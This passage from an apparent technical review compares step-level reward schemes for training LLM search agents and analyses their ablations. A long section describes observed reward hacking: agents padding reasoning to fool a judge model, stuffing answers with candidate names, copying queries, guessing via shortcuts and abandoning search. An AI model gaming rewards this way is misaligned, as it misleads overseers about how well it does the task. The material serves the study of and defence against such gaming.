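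|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPO, 8 billion | +1.5 | 6 | 0 | −4.3 to −0.3 |
| STAMP, 30 billion | +3.5 | 8 | 3 | −4.2 to +1.8 |
| EG-GRPO, 4 billion | +5.0 | 5 | 5 | +2.4 to +4.3 |

Some of these versions should do badly because they leave out something the method needs. For example, SAPO's worst result came from giving every entity the same value regardless of distance, as E-GRPO does. The results of changing the weight are more informative. With $\lambda = 0$, SAPO is the same as GRPO and averages 23.9%, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it averages 25.4%. A weight of 0.3 should fall between the two, but it gave 23.2%, lower than either.

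STAMP shows the same pattern. Reducing the credit per entity or relation from 0.03 to 0.01 makes the method more like GRPO, but accuracy fell to 38.7%, below both GRPO's 39.9% and the full method's 43.4%. Ordinary variation between runs, like that among Jayadas and colleagues' small agents, is a simpler explanation, though a real effect could also produce these results.

STAMP's cap is harder to judge. Xu and colleagues say it takes effect only when a lot of evidence falls on one step, which suggests it should rarely matter. But removing it lowered BrowseComp accuracy from 20.9% to 16.3%, and so did raising it from 0.10 to 0.15. This agreement is some evidence that large credits do harm. Lowering the cap to 0.05 also hurt accuracy, so the method works only in a narrow range of caps.

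EG-GRPO's results vary more smoothly. As its weight rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, average accuracy goes from 27.3% to 30.7%, 32.3%, 30.5% and 29.7%. This is the most convincing pattern of the three, but the comparisons all appear to use the same GRPO run. If that run scored low by chance, every version of EG-GRPO would look better than it is. Similarly, a GRPO run that scored high by chance would make every version of SAPO look worse than it is. None of the three papers reports repeat training runs that could show whether this happened, and the developers of SAPO and STAMP, like Luo and colleagues, seem to have compared settings on their test benchmarks.

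### What tied groups imply

SAPO and STAMP both scale a step's credit by the outcome advantage, as Huang and colleagues also note. When every rollout in a group gets the same outcome reward, that advantage is zero, so no step gets credit. For example, if all eight rollouts on the *Revenant* question fail but three of them find *Titanic*, neither method reinforces the searches that found it.

This undercuts the usual argument that entity rewards let the agent learn from questions it never answers correctly. Any gain SAPO and STAMP make over GRPO must come from mixed groups, where outcome-only training already provides a signal. These methods also don't help on the hardest questions, where most groups contain only wrong answers.

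STAMP on top of E-GRPO is an exception, because E-GRPO leaves fewer groups tied. If step credit helped most in all-wrong groups, this combination should have gained the most, but it gained the least of the three. This isn't a clean test, since the team may not have used the published E-GRPO rule.

EG-GRPO adds its step credit to the outcome advantage instead of using the credit to scale that advantage. Its formula therefore allows a search that finds new evidence to earn a positive advantage even when every answer in the group is wrong. The search can also earn one in a failed rollout of a mixed group, which STAMP rules out. In Luo and colleagues' tests, EG-GRPO beat STAMP by an average of 4.1 points at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger, but the methods also differ in what they credit and which steps they compare. Luo and colleagues did not train a version without step credit in tied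 groups, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from those groups.

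## A matched test of what to reward and where

The step-level methods described so far each changed both which evidence earns credit and which part of the rollout receives it. Huang and colleagues varied these separately, training Qwen3-4B under 13 conditions with the same questions, search engine and training budget. Crediting the search that found the evidence raised average word-overlap F1 by 3.1 points over outcome-only training, while spreading credit for the same evidence over the whole rollout raised it by 1.4 points.

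### Questions with a passage for every step

The team built its questions from pairs of entities that appear in the same Wikipedia sentence and that Wikidata links by a relation. It joined these relations into chains, or into pairs of conditions that only one entity meets, such as the one university that two people attended. A language model described the starting entity without naming it, and a template turned the result into a question. Of the 14,000 training questions, 2,500 have one hop, 3,300 have two, 4,900 have three and 3,300 have four.

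Each question comes with its sub-questions, their answers and the passages that support them. The agent searches the Wikipedia copy that supplied those passages, so the copy contains the evidence for every question. This avoids the problem that Zhao, Ding and colleagues found with the 2018 copy, which was missing documents.

Each search returned three 100-word passages, and each rollout had at most four turns. Training used five rollouts per question, and the outcome reward was the F1 score of the final answer.

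### Three measures of progress

Huang and colleagues compared three ways of measuring what an agent has found:

- Coverage is the share of sub-questions for which the agent has retrieved all the supporting passages.
- Coverage with prerequisites counts a sub-question only once the sub-questions it depends on also count.
- Answer match is 1 if any retrieved document contains the final answer and 0 otherwise.

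One of the questions asks which dynasty the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. Answering it requires a chain of three facts: (A) the king was Naratheinkha, (B) his father was Narathu, and (C) Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty. In one rollout, the first search returned the passages for A and C but not the one for B. Coverage is then 2/3, but coverage with prerequisites is 1/3 because C depends on B. If the next search finds B, coverage rises by 1/3 and coverage with prerequisites rises by 2/3, since C now counts as well.

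With all three measures, a search receives credit only if it raises the measure above its previous best, so repeating a successful search receives no credit.

Coverage resembles entity matching, but it rewards passages tied to sub-answers instead of names. To count, a retrieved passage has to come from the right paragraph of the right page and contain a marked mention of the sub-answer. On the *Revenant* question, an unrelated passage that mentions DiCaprio wouldn't count. Unlike E-GRPO's reward, coverage doesn't depend on the agent's thoughts, and it applies to right answers as well as wrong ones.

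### Spreading the credit or placing it

Scalar credit is a trajectory-level bonus. If $r_i$ is the F1 of rollout $i$'s answer and $\phi_i$ is the progress it has made by the end, its reward is

$$
R_i = r_i + 0.25\,\phi_i.
$$

GRPO then turns these rewards into one advantage per rollout, as usual.

Local credit keeps the outcome advantage $A_i$ and adds a term to the tokens of each search query:

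$$
A_{it}^{\text{query}} = A_i + 0.5\, z_{it}\, \frac{L_{it}}{Q_{it}}.
$$

Here $z_{it}$ is the progress made by search $t$, standardised against search $t$ in the other rollouts for the same question. $L_{it}$ is the length of the whole tool call and $Q_{it}$ is the length of the query inside it, so the ratio concentrates the call's credit on the query.

Suppose five rollouts attempt the *Revenant* question, which has three sub-questions. One finds all three passages and answers correctly. A near-miss finds the passages for DiCaprio and *Titanic* but answers wrongly, and the other three find nothing. Both productive rollouts find DiCaprio on their first search. The table gives the resulting advantages, with the length ratio set to 1 for simplicity. (Huang and colleagues divide by the sample standard deviation, and so does the table.)

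| Part of the rollout | Outcome-only | Scalar credit | Local credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rollout, first query | +1.79 | +1.77 | +2.34 |
| Right rollout, final answer | +1.79 | +1.77 | +1.79 |
| Near-miss, first query | −0.45 | −0.21 | +0.10 |
| Near-miss, final answer | −0.45 | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| Failure, first query | −0.45 | −0.52 | −0.81 |
| Failure, final answer | −0.45 | −0.52 | −0.45 |

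Scalar credit halves the penalty on everything in the near-miss, including its wrong answer. Local credit reinforces the search for DiCaprio instead of penalizing it, and leaves the penalty on the wrong answer unchanged. EG-GRPO, from Luo and colleagues, can also turn a penalty into reinforcement, but STAMP and the graph-distance reward can't.

An agent that finds both DiCaprio and *Titanic* in its first search has less left to find, so comparing searches by position may make its second search look worse than that of a slower rollout. EG-GRPO reduces this problem by matching knowledge states.

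### Accuracy under each reward

The table gives F1 in per cent. The last two columns are averages over all the questions in each group, and the overall average also includes three mostly single-hop benchmarks.

| Reward | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Multi-hop average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 57.30 | 53.74 | 24.93 | 57.73 | 46.26 | 51.25 |
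| Coverage, scalar | 59.26 | 57.54 | 25.69 | 59.51 | 48.40 | 52.64 |
| Coverage with prerequisites, scalar | 57.81 | 58.42 | 25.11 | 59.54 | 48.05 | 52.82 |
| Answer match, scalar | 59.27 | 57.11 | 25.89 | 60.21 | 48.38 | 52.66 |
| Coverage, local | 62.82 | 58.91 | 28.84 | 61.91 | 51.07 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites, local | 60.96 | 59.49 | 25.49 | 58.29 | 49.37 | 52.96 |
| Answer match, local | 59.26 | 59.13 | 27.23 | 59.01 | 49.33 | 53.51 |

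Local coverage did best overall. Like TIPS, it helped most on multi-hop questions, where it gained 4.81 points, compared with 1.23 on the others.

Local answer match produced almost three-quarters of the overall gain without needing a list of intermediate evidence. Using that evidence added another 0.8 points overall and 1.7 on multi-hop questions. With scalar credit, the three measures finished within 0.2 points of one another, so the intermediate evidence made no visible difference. Scalar answer match gained 1.4 points in this test, although it closely resembles the retrieval reward that failed to help Jin, Yoon and colleagues' agents.

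Requiring prerequisites lowered F1 by 1.4 points with local credit and raised it by 0.2 with scalar credit. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure and the placement of credit need to be designed together. However, the two versions of coverage differed at some point in only 310 (4%) of a sample of 7,680 earlier training rollouts. Only 21 rollouts included a search that received delayed credit for evidence found earlier. A real effect is possible because each difference can also change the credit of other rollouts in its group, but with rewards this similar, the 1.4-point gap may just be variation between single runs.

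The team reports one score per condition and no repeated training runs, but two other papers indicate how much scores are likely to vary between runs. In *TreeHCA*, Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B search agent with three seeds, and its average exact match on multi-hop questions had a standard deviation of 0.75 points. *SD-Search* (2026) reports about 0.8 points over five seeds, averaged across single-hop and multi-hop benchmarks. If the variation is similar here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

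Local coverage scored 3.4 points higher than outcome-only training on exact match, about three times that standard deviation. Scalar coverage scored 2.0 points higher. Chance could fairly easily produce the 1.4-point gap between the two. If these agents varied as much as the 0.8-billion-parameter ones of Jayadas and colleagues, even the 3.4-point gain would not be clearly distinguishable from chance. The team also used the benchmarks to guide decisions during development, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

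Local and scalar credit differed in strength as well as placement. The team fixed the scalar weight at 0.25 after checking that it would rarely change which rollouts ranked higher. Among pairs of saved rollouts with different F1 scores, the bonus reversed the order of 0.57% under coverage with prerequisites and 1.49% under answer match. Local credit had a weight of 0.5, multiplied by the length ratio. The team acknowledges that a fairer comparison would match the strength of the updates.

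### Shuffling the credit

A separate control changes only which searches receive local credit. Huang and colleagues calculated the credit for each search, then shuffled it among searches at the same position across rollouts for the same question. A search that found nothing could now receive the credit for finding DiCaprio. The total credit stayed the same and still went only to query tokens.

| Local credit | Overall F1, correctly placed | Overall F1, shuffled | Multi-hop loss | Single-hop loss |
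|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 54.34 | 52.22 | 3.73 | 0.39 |
| Answer match | 53.51 | 50.39 | 4.75 | 1.35 |

The shuffled runs are the best evidence in the study that placement matters. Shuffled coverage scored slightly below scalar coverage, and shuffled answer match fell below outcome-only training. If local credit worked only by making updates stronger or noisier, shuffling it should have made little difference.

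The shuffle was also fairly mild. In the *Revenant* example, two first queries have positive credit and three have negative credit, so a random shuffle would leave just over half with the same sign on average. This may partly explain why shuffled coverage still scored one point above outcome-only training, though a difference that small between single runs could also be chance.

### Credit in tied groups

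The usual argument for evidence rewards implies that the benefit comes mainly from tied groups. To test this, the team trained some agents with local credit only in tied groups, and others with local credit only in groups whose answers had different scores. Both kept the outcome advantage throughout.

| Where local credit applied | Coverage | Answer match |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 54.34 | 53.51 |
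| Only groups with different scores | 54.02 | 52.07 |
| Only tied groups | 52.07 | 51.32 |
| Nowhere (outcome-only) | 51.25 | 51.25 |

Local coverage helped mostly in groups where outcome-only training already had a signal, rather than in all-wrong groups, probably by identifying which searches in those rollouts deserved the credit. Removing local credit from every tied group, including the all-wrong ones, lowered F1 by only 0.32 points and left about 90% of the gain. Keeping local credit only in tied groups lowered F1 by 2.27 points and left about a quarter of the gain.

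The answer-match results are less clear. Both restrictions removed most of the 2.26-point gain. Removing credit from tied groups reduced it by 1.44 points, and keeping credit only in those groups reduced it by 2.19.

A sample of saved rollouts helps explain why tied groups contributed so little. Of 768 groups, 332 were tied, and in 183 of those every answer had an F1 of zero. Only 35 of the 183 contained rollouts that differed in total progress, whether measured by answer match or by coverage with prerequisites. In the other 148, all five rollouts had made equal progress, so a scalar bonus based on either measure would also have been tied. The share of groups in which outcome-only reward gives no signal therefore doesn't show how often an evidence reward would supply one.

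Both restrictions reduced the total amount of local credit, and Huang and colleagues did not increase the remaining credit to compensate. Credit in tied groups may have had less effect simply because there was less of it. They also tested only short searches on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, with one model and one retriever. Credit in tied groups could matter more on the hardest deep-research questions, where all-wrong groups are more common and rollouts with dozens of searches have more room to differ in what they find.

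### Finding evidence and using it

To see what training had changed, Huang and colleagues ran the outcome-only and local-coverage agents on 1,200 questions they had held back from training.

| Measure | Outcome-only | Local coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage | 27.51% | 31.97% |
| Questions with no coverage | 616 | 551 |
| Questions with full coverage | 142 | 167 |
| Searches per question | 2.45 | 2.55 |

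The local-coverage agent found more of the evidence with hardly any more searches, so its queries had probably improved. Some increase in coverage is unsurprising because its training rewarded coverage directly. The questions also weren't entirely new, since 507 of them shared evidence with training questions.

The local-coverage agent did not clearly get better at using what it found. When the team grouped questions by coverage, the two agents had similar F1 at the same coverage level. This fits the design of local credit, which changes the updates only for query tokens and gives no extra guidance on how to read a passage or choose an answer. The comparison is rough, though, because similar F1 could still reflect an improvement if the local-coverage agent reached a given coverage level on harder questions.

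One pair of rollouts shows how coverage can rise without improving accuracy. The agents had to find where a historian of film and history had been a professor since 1966. The outcome-only agent needed three searches to identify Robert Rosenstone and his university, Caltech. The local-coverage agent found both on its first search, which is the improvement the team wanted. It then searched again and found a career passage that raised its coverage from 1/2 to 1, so it earned credit for evidence it didn't need. Both agents answered correctly.

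Other forms of step-level credit can encourage much more unnecessary searching. In Zhao, Ding and colleagues' comparison, the IGPO agent averaged 3.0 searches on held-out questions, and about 40% of what it retrieved overlapped with earlier results, compared with 2.0 searches and 4% overlap for the outcome-only agent. They suggest that when an answer is wrong, IGPO's reward for individual searches dominates the update and pushes the agent to keep searching.

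How much an agent gains from better searching also depends on why it fails. Five of the six agents that Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested found no gold document in most of their failures, which suggests that many agents could benefit from a reward for finding evidence. The exception, Kimi K2.6, found at least one gold document in just over half of its failures, and in 71.4% of those it retrieved every gold document for the question.

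## How agents game entity rewards and outcome-only rewards

An agent games a reward when it raises its score without getting better at the task. Researchers observed this in early experiments with E-GRPO and with several similar rewards. Entity rewards have other loopholes, but the published runs don't show agents exploiting them. Outcome-only reward is harder to game because the answer has to be right, but a right answer gets full credit even if the agent guessed it or ignored part of the question.

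### Gaming that researchers observed

In preliminary experiments for E-GRPO, Zhao and colleagues used a language model to judge which entities an agent's thoughts mentioned. The agent learned to pad its thoughts with plausible phrases, and the judge counted entities that the thoughts didn't mention. On the *Revenant* question, for example, a long passage about "the star's great romantic epic of the late 1990s" might be counted as a mention of *Titanic*. Zhao and colleagues chose exact string matching instead, partly because vague phrases can't produce a match. They don't report how often the padding led to false matches or how it affected accuracy.

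An agent can also game string matching by writing more names. One of the answer rewards tested in *MaskSearch* (2025) was word-level recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the agent's answer. The agent learned to fill its answers with irrelevant text. Adding a penalty shortened the answers, but the agent then listed several candidates in the remaining space. A language-model judge beat these two rewards by 34.71 and 19.48 in the developers' evaluation. Although these rewards scored the final answer, E-GRPO's match rate is also a form of recall with no penalty for wrong names.

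*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent whose reward summed five terms. Word-overlap F1 measured correctness, and a grounding bonus rewarded answers whose words matched the retrieved passages. The other three terms penalized extra searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact match on held-out questions had fallen to 19.9%, from 26.8% at step 500. The run broke down at step 1,302, and again at step 1,416 after Verma doubled the maximum length.

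The recorded figures at step 1,000 show about one query per question and a grounding score of about 88%. They suggest that the agent learned to search once and then answer with words from the results, although Verma says it learned to search a lot and look well grounded. Any director's name in the results would count as grounded, even the wrong one. A later run with the same kind of summed reward got worse without collapsing, so the full collapse may not be typical.

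Models can also game retrieval rewards. In *SAGE* (2025), a model was rewarded for rewriting search queries so that they retrieved better documents. The search engine already did well on the original queries, so the model learned to copy them. The developers added a penalty for exact copies, although as described, changing a single word would avoid it. *QREF* discourages copying by giving ten times as much reward for an entity that only the rewritten queries find as for one that the original queries also find.

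In the InfoAgent experiments of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, the reward rose while accuracy didn't. This alone doesn't show gaming, because a larger weight on entities raises the average reward even if the agent behaves the same way.

### Loopholes in entity matching

In the failed attempt at the polar question, the agent guessed that Julius von Payer's page might mention the Founder's Medal, and string matching would count that guess. In the same thought, the agent also named the Patron's Medal, which it later concluded Payer had won. E-GRPO would therefore credit the agent for naming the Founder's Medal, even though that medal played no part in its conclusion.

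The agent had trained on outcome-only reward and gained nothing by naming the medal, so this was not gaming. The successful E-GRPO agent also wrote the medal's full name before confirming it, while reasoning about what it still had to check. But an agent trained on entity matches could learn to do this deliberately, because naming both medals takes only a few words and guarantees a match.

E-GRPO divides each rollout's entity match rate by the best rate in its group, which strengthens the incentive to list names. Suppose a question has four entities, and a group contains one right answer and seven wrong ones that each found two entities. Each wrong rollout gets a reward of 0.30 and has an advantage of −0.38. If one of them lists enough candidates to match all four entities, its reward stays at 0.30, but the rewards of the other six wrong rollouts drop to 0.15. Its advantage rises to +0.09,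 so the update reinforces both the list and the wrong answer.

Under E-GRPO, an agent must give an answer to earn reward for the entities it collects, but the answer can be wrong. This is how the less accurate agent in the earlier two-policy example could earn the higher reward.

Rewards based on search results can also credit accidental matches. Huang and colleagues warn that an answer string can occur in an unrelated passage, so a search for famous directors of the 1990s could satisfy their answer-match measure.

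Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that gaming did not dominate their final training runs, since accuracy rose along with the match rate. A more direct check, which the team doesn't report, would be the share of credited names that had not yet appeared in any search result. An increase in that share during training would suggest that the agent was learning to guess or to rely on memory.

### Right answers from guesses and shortcuts

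Zhang, Lv and colleagues give an example of a shortcut that receives full reward under outcome-only training. A long training question starts with a charity that funds three health organisations. The clues lead through a hospital to a Canadian city, its bus station, a highway and a scenic road, and the question asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. The agent trained with outcome-only reward never identified the city as Kingston, Ontario. It guessed Ottawa, then found the road from the last few clues and gave the correct answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission.

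This is a sensible way to answer if the last clues are distinctive enough, but it fails when they aren't. One BrowseComp question asks for the nationality of a journalist who researched a novel with a spy's help. After 37 rounds, the same agent had identified neither the spy nor the journalist. It chose a well-known American columnist who writes spy novels and answered "American". The correct answer was Australian. If the journalist had been American, both outcome-only reward and E-GRPO would have given this guess full reward.

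To see how common shortcuts were, the team broke down a set of BrowseComp questions that all the agents had solved into single facts, an average of 10.1 per question. They then counted how many facts each 30-billion-parameter agent supported with citations and connected to its answer. The average was 4.5 before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after outcome-only training and 5.2 after C-GRPO. C-GRPO's increase is unsurprising, since it trains agents on this measure. Outcome-only training reduced support by only half a fact per question. The count leaves out facts the agent checked but didn't cite.

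The outcome-only agents' accuracy results are consistent with a habit of taking shortcuts. With the 64,000-token context used in training, these agents beat their starting models on every benchmark at both model sizes, but with 128,000 tokens they did worse than those models in four of eight comparisons.

| Agent, tested with 128,000 tokens | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
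|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| 4 billion, outcome-only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 4 billion, C-GRPO | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| 30 billion, before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| 30 billion, outcome-only | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| 30 billion, C-GRPO | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

Zhang, Lv and colleagues blame the losses on shortcuts and invented facts. The outcome-only agent made fewer tool calls as training went on, apart from one brief rise, while the C-GRPO agent began searching more after an initial fall. But the agent's apparent tendency to finish within the training limit could produce the same pattern. The losses are also small, at most about five questions (on GAIA), and the scores come from single training runs.

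### Reasoning that doesn't match the evidence

An agent can also reach the right answer while ignoring its search results in its written reasoning. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured this in existing search agents, including Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA. A language model judged whether the thought after each set of search results used them properly, and a string match checked whether the final answer appeared in the last thought. The table gives percentages on HotpotQA for agents with 7 billion parameters.

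| Agent | Exact match | Thoughts that use the results | Answers found in the last thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA | 42.4 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

Across the four agents, accuracy varies by three points, while the use of search results varies by more than 40. The final-answer score is therefore a poor indicator of how well an agent's thoughts reflect its evidence. All four had already gone through reinforcement learning, so these figures can't show whether outcome-only training made the reasoning worse or just failed to improve it.

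A low score doesn't always mean that the agent ignored the evidence. The format-reward version of Search-R1 often issued its next query without writing anything about the passages it had just read. It was still as accurate as the ordinary version, so it probably used the passages anyway. E-GRPO's match rate depends on what the agent writes down, so an agent could raise it by describing its findings more fully, even if it found nothing more.

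Xu, Wu and colleagues then trained a Search-R1 agent with a small added reward, weighted at 0.05, for thoughts that used the search results. Their method, VERITAS, raised average exact match on seven benchmarks from 43.1% to 44.7%. Three more runs with different seeds scored between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to a lucky run of VERITAS. The team doesn't report repeat runs of the baseline, however.

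When the team applied the reward from the start, the faithfulness score reached 76.6%, compared with 69.7% when they introduced it after the first pass through the data. But exact match with the early reward was only 43.3%. They call this reward hacking, but also suggest that the early reward kept the agent from exploring other strategies, which would be a different problem. The two are hard to tell apart because the same model supplied the reward and scored faithfulness after training, so a higher score could mean better reasoning or writing that suited that model.

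### Agents that stop searching or answering

Outcome-only reward doesn't depend on the search itself, so an agent can stop searching without any direct penalty. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) reports this happening in a system of several cooperating agents. Its developers trained the searcher with an outcome-based reward and tested the system on a fixed set of 1,000 questions. At step 300, all but 0.5% of attempts included a search. By step 400, none did, and exact match had fallen from 26.0% to 21.8%. The system still divided questions into subtasks and wrote reports. In 20,000 later test attempts, it did both 99.5% of the time, without a single recorded search.

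This was a failure but not gaming, since accuracy fell. The best earlier checkpoint had scored 30.9%, so the system kept about 70% of its peak accuracy without searching. On questions like these, searching adds only modestly to the reward. The developers caution that the run doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of their other training choices. Rewarding names in thoughts wouldn't necessarily prevent this failure, because the agent could supply them from memory, but rewarding names in search results would at least require a search.

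By contrast, when Verma trained an agent on word-overlap F1 alone, the agent made many redundant searches that didn't improve its answers, and its training collapsed.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* that agents trained on F1 alone sometimes stopped answering questions. Accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed fairly stable, but the share they answered fell sharply. A missing answer and a wrong one both earned zero, so a failing agent had no incentive to answer.

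The team fixed this by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered. Average exact match rose from 39.1% to 42.9% for a 7-billion-parameter agent and from 28.8% to 32.1% for a 3-billion-parameter one. An agent could still avoid the first penalty with one pointless search, a kind of risk the team acknowledges. E-GRPO also encourages answering once the agent has named at least one listed entity, because a wrong answer then earns more than no answer.

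### What each defence costs

Developers have tried several ways to make gaming harder.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string matching | Credit for vague phrases | Misses unlisted spellings and still counts guesses |
| Credit only for new evidence | Collecting the same reward twice | Gives nothing for confirming a doubtful fact |
| Caps and search penalties | A bonus large enough to outweigh the answer | Need tuning, and may discourage useful searches |
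| Prerequisites | Early credit for a fact found out of order | Need a record of how facts depend on one another, and can delay credit |
| Citations checked against pages | Credit for invented or merely remembered names | Needs a judging model, and ignores useful pages the agent doesn't cite |
| Bonus only for right answers | Earning reward by collecting entities alone | Teaches nothing from near-misses |

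Ng and colleagues described a bicycle agent that rode in circles to collect its progress reward repeatedly. It is the classic example of why a reward should count only new evidence. E-GRPO and the measures of Huang and colleagues both avoid this problem by rewarding the same evidence only once.

Caps limit how much an agent can gain. In STAMP, from Xu, Xu and colleagues, the total credit depends on the question, not the length of the rollout. For a question with three hidden entities and three relations, each worth 0.03, the total can't exceed 0.18 however many searches the agent makes. Methods that check citations also need to limit how many pages they check, because an agent could otherwise cite everything it had seen. C-GRPO checks at most 20 pages, and STAMP has a similar limit.

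Hao and colleagues added a search penalty to DynaSearcher so that the agent wouldn't pursue recall alone. But each further search adds less to the penalty than the one before, so the penalty does least to deter an agent that already searches far too much. Suppose a question has three supporting passages and the agent has one left to find. Under the penalty formula, the first search beyond the expected number raises the reward on average if it has at least a 30% chance of finding the passage. The eleventh needs only about a 10% chance.

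Prerequisites stop an agent from getting immediate credit for a late fact that it found by luck. But the search that later finds the missing prerequisite gets credit for both facts, which is a drawback for a method meant to credit the right search.

### Why one judge failed and others worked

Zhao and colleagues rejected a judging model for E-GRPO because the agent fooled it, while Xu, Xu and colleagues found that replacing their judge with string matching made STAMP much worse. The two results are compatible because the judges read different text. E-GRPO's judge read the agent's thoughts, which the agent could pad with whatever the judge seemed to accept. STAMP's judge reads web pages that the agent cited but didn't write, and decides whether they support a specific fact. The agent can choose which pages to cite but can't edit them. STAMP also discards any citation to a page the agent never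 encountered during the rollout.

The judge in *MaskSearch* read the agent's writing only to assess its final answer, which leaves less room for padding than pages of free-form thoughts. VERITAS falls between these cases, since its reward model compares the agent's thoughts with the search results. The agent writes one of those two inputs, so a persuasive summary could still mislead the reward model.

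In the first of its three checks, C-GRPO's judge examines the agent's final response, and in the second it examines the cited pages.

An agent can still game the reward by finding well-documented facts that have nothing to do with its answer. The third check prevents this by requiring a chain of supported facts that leads to the answer. Without this check, the 4-billion-parameter agent's average accuracy fell from 36.6% to 31.9%. Zhang, Lv and colleagues say that it learned to find entities that satisfied isolated clues but were unrelated to its answer. Removing the separate step of identifying entities instead lowered the average less, to 34.3%. All three versions beat outcome-only training, which averaged 28.7%.

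### Paying the bonus only for right answers

The strongest defence against agents collecting entities for their own sake is to give no bonus for a wrong answer. C-GRPO follows this rule and gives a right answer a reward between 0.7 and 1, depending on how well the agent supports it. With the shorter context, C-GRPO beat outcome-only training by an average of 5.1 points across the four benchmarks at 4 billion parameters and 2.6 points at 30 billion. With the longer context, the gains were 8.0 and 6.0 points. Other teams got weaker results from C-GRPO than its developers did, as was also the case with E-GRPO.

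*HiPRAG* (2025) uses a similar condition, giving a bonus for an efficient search process only when both the answer and the format are correct. Verma's more gradual version multiplies the sum of the bonus and penalty terms by a factor that is 0 for an answer with no correct words, about 0.31 for one with an F1 of 0.5, and about 0.73 for a fully correct one. In Verma's experiments, the agent trained with this rule did better than the one whose reward simply added the terms.

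These rules can still reinforce a lucky guess. Suppose a group of eight contains one well-supported right answer, one unsupported guess that happens to be right and six wrong answers. Under C-GRPO, the guess receives a reward of 0.7 and has an advantage of +1.30, compared with +1.73 under outcome-only reward. The update still reinforces the guess strongly, though less than the supported answer, which has an advantage of +2.10. If the other seven answers are all right and fully supported, the guess has an advantage of −2.65. C-GRPO therefore discourages guessing mainly on questions that the agent can already answer properly.

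The drawback of C-GRPO is that the agent no longer learns from near-misses, which was the original purpose of entity rewards. When every answer in a group is wrong, C-GRPO gives them all the same reward, whereas E-GRPO can learn from them if their match rates differ. When every answer is right, C-GRPO can still distinguish well-supported answers from poorly supported ones, but E-GRPO can't.

Verma similarly warns that on very hard tasks, a bonus that depends on correctness almost never applies, and suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions. Zhang, Lv and colleagues trained on worked examples before using C-GRPO.
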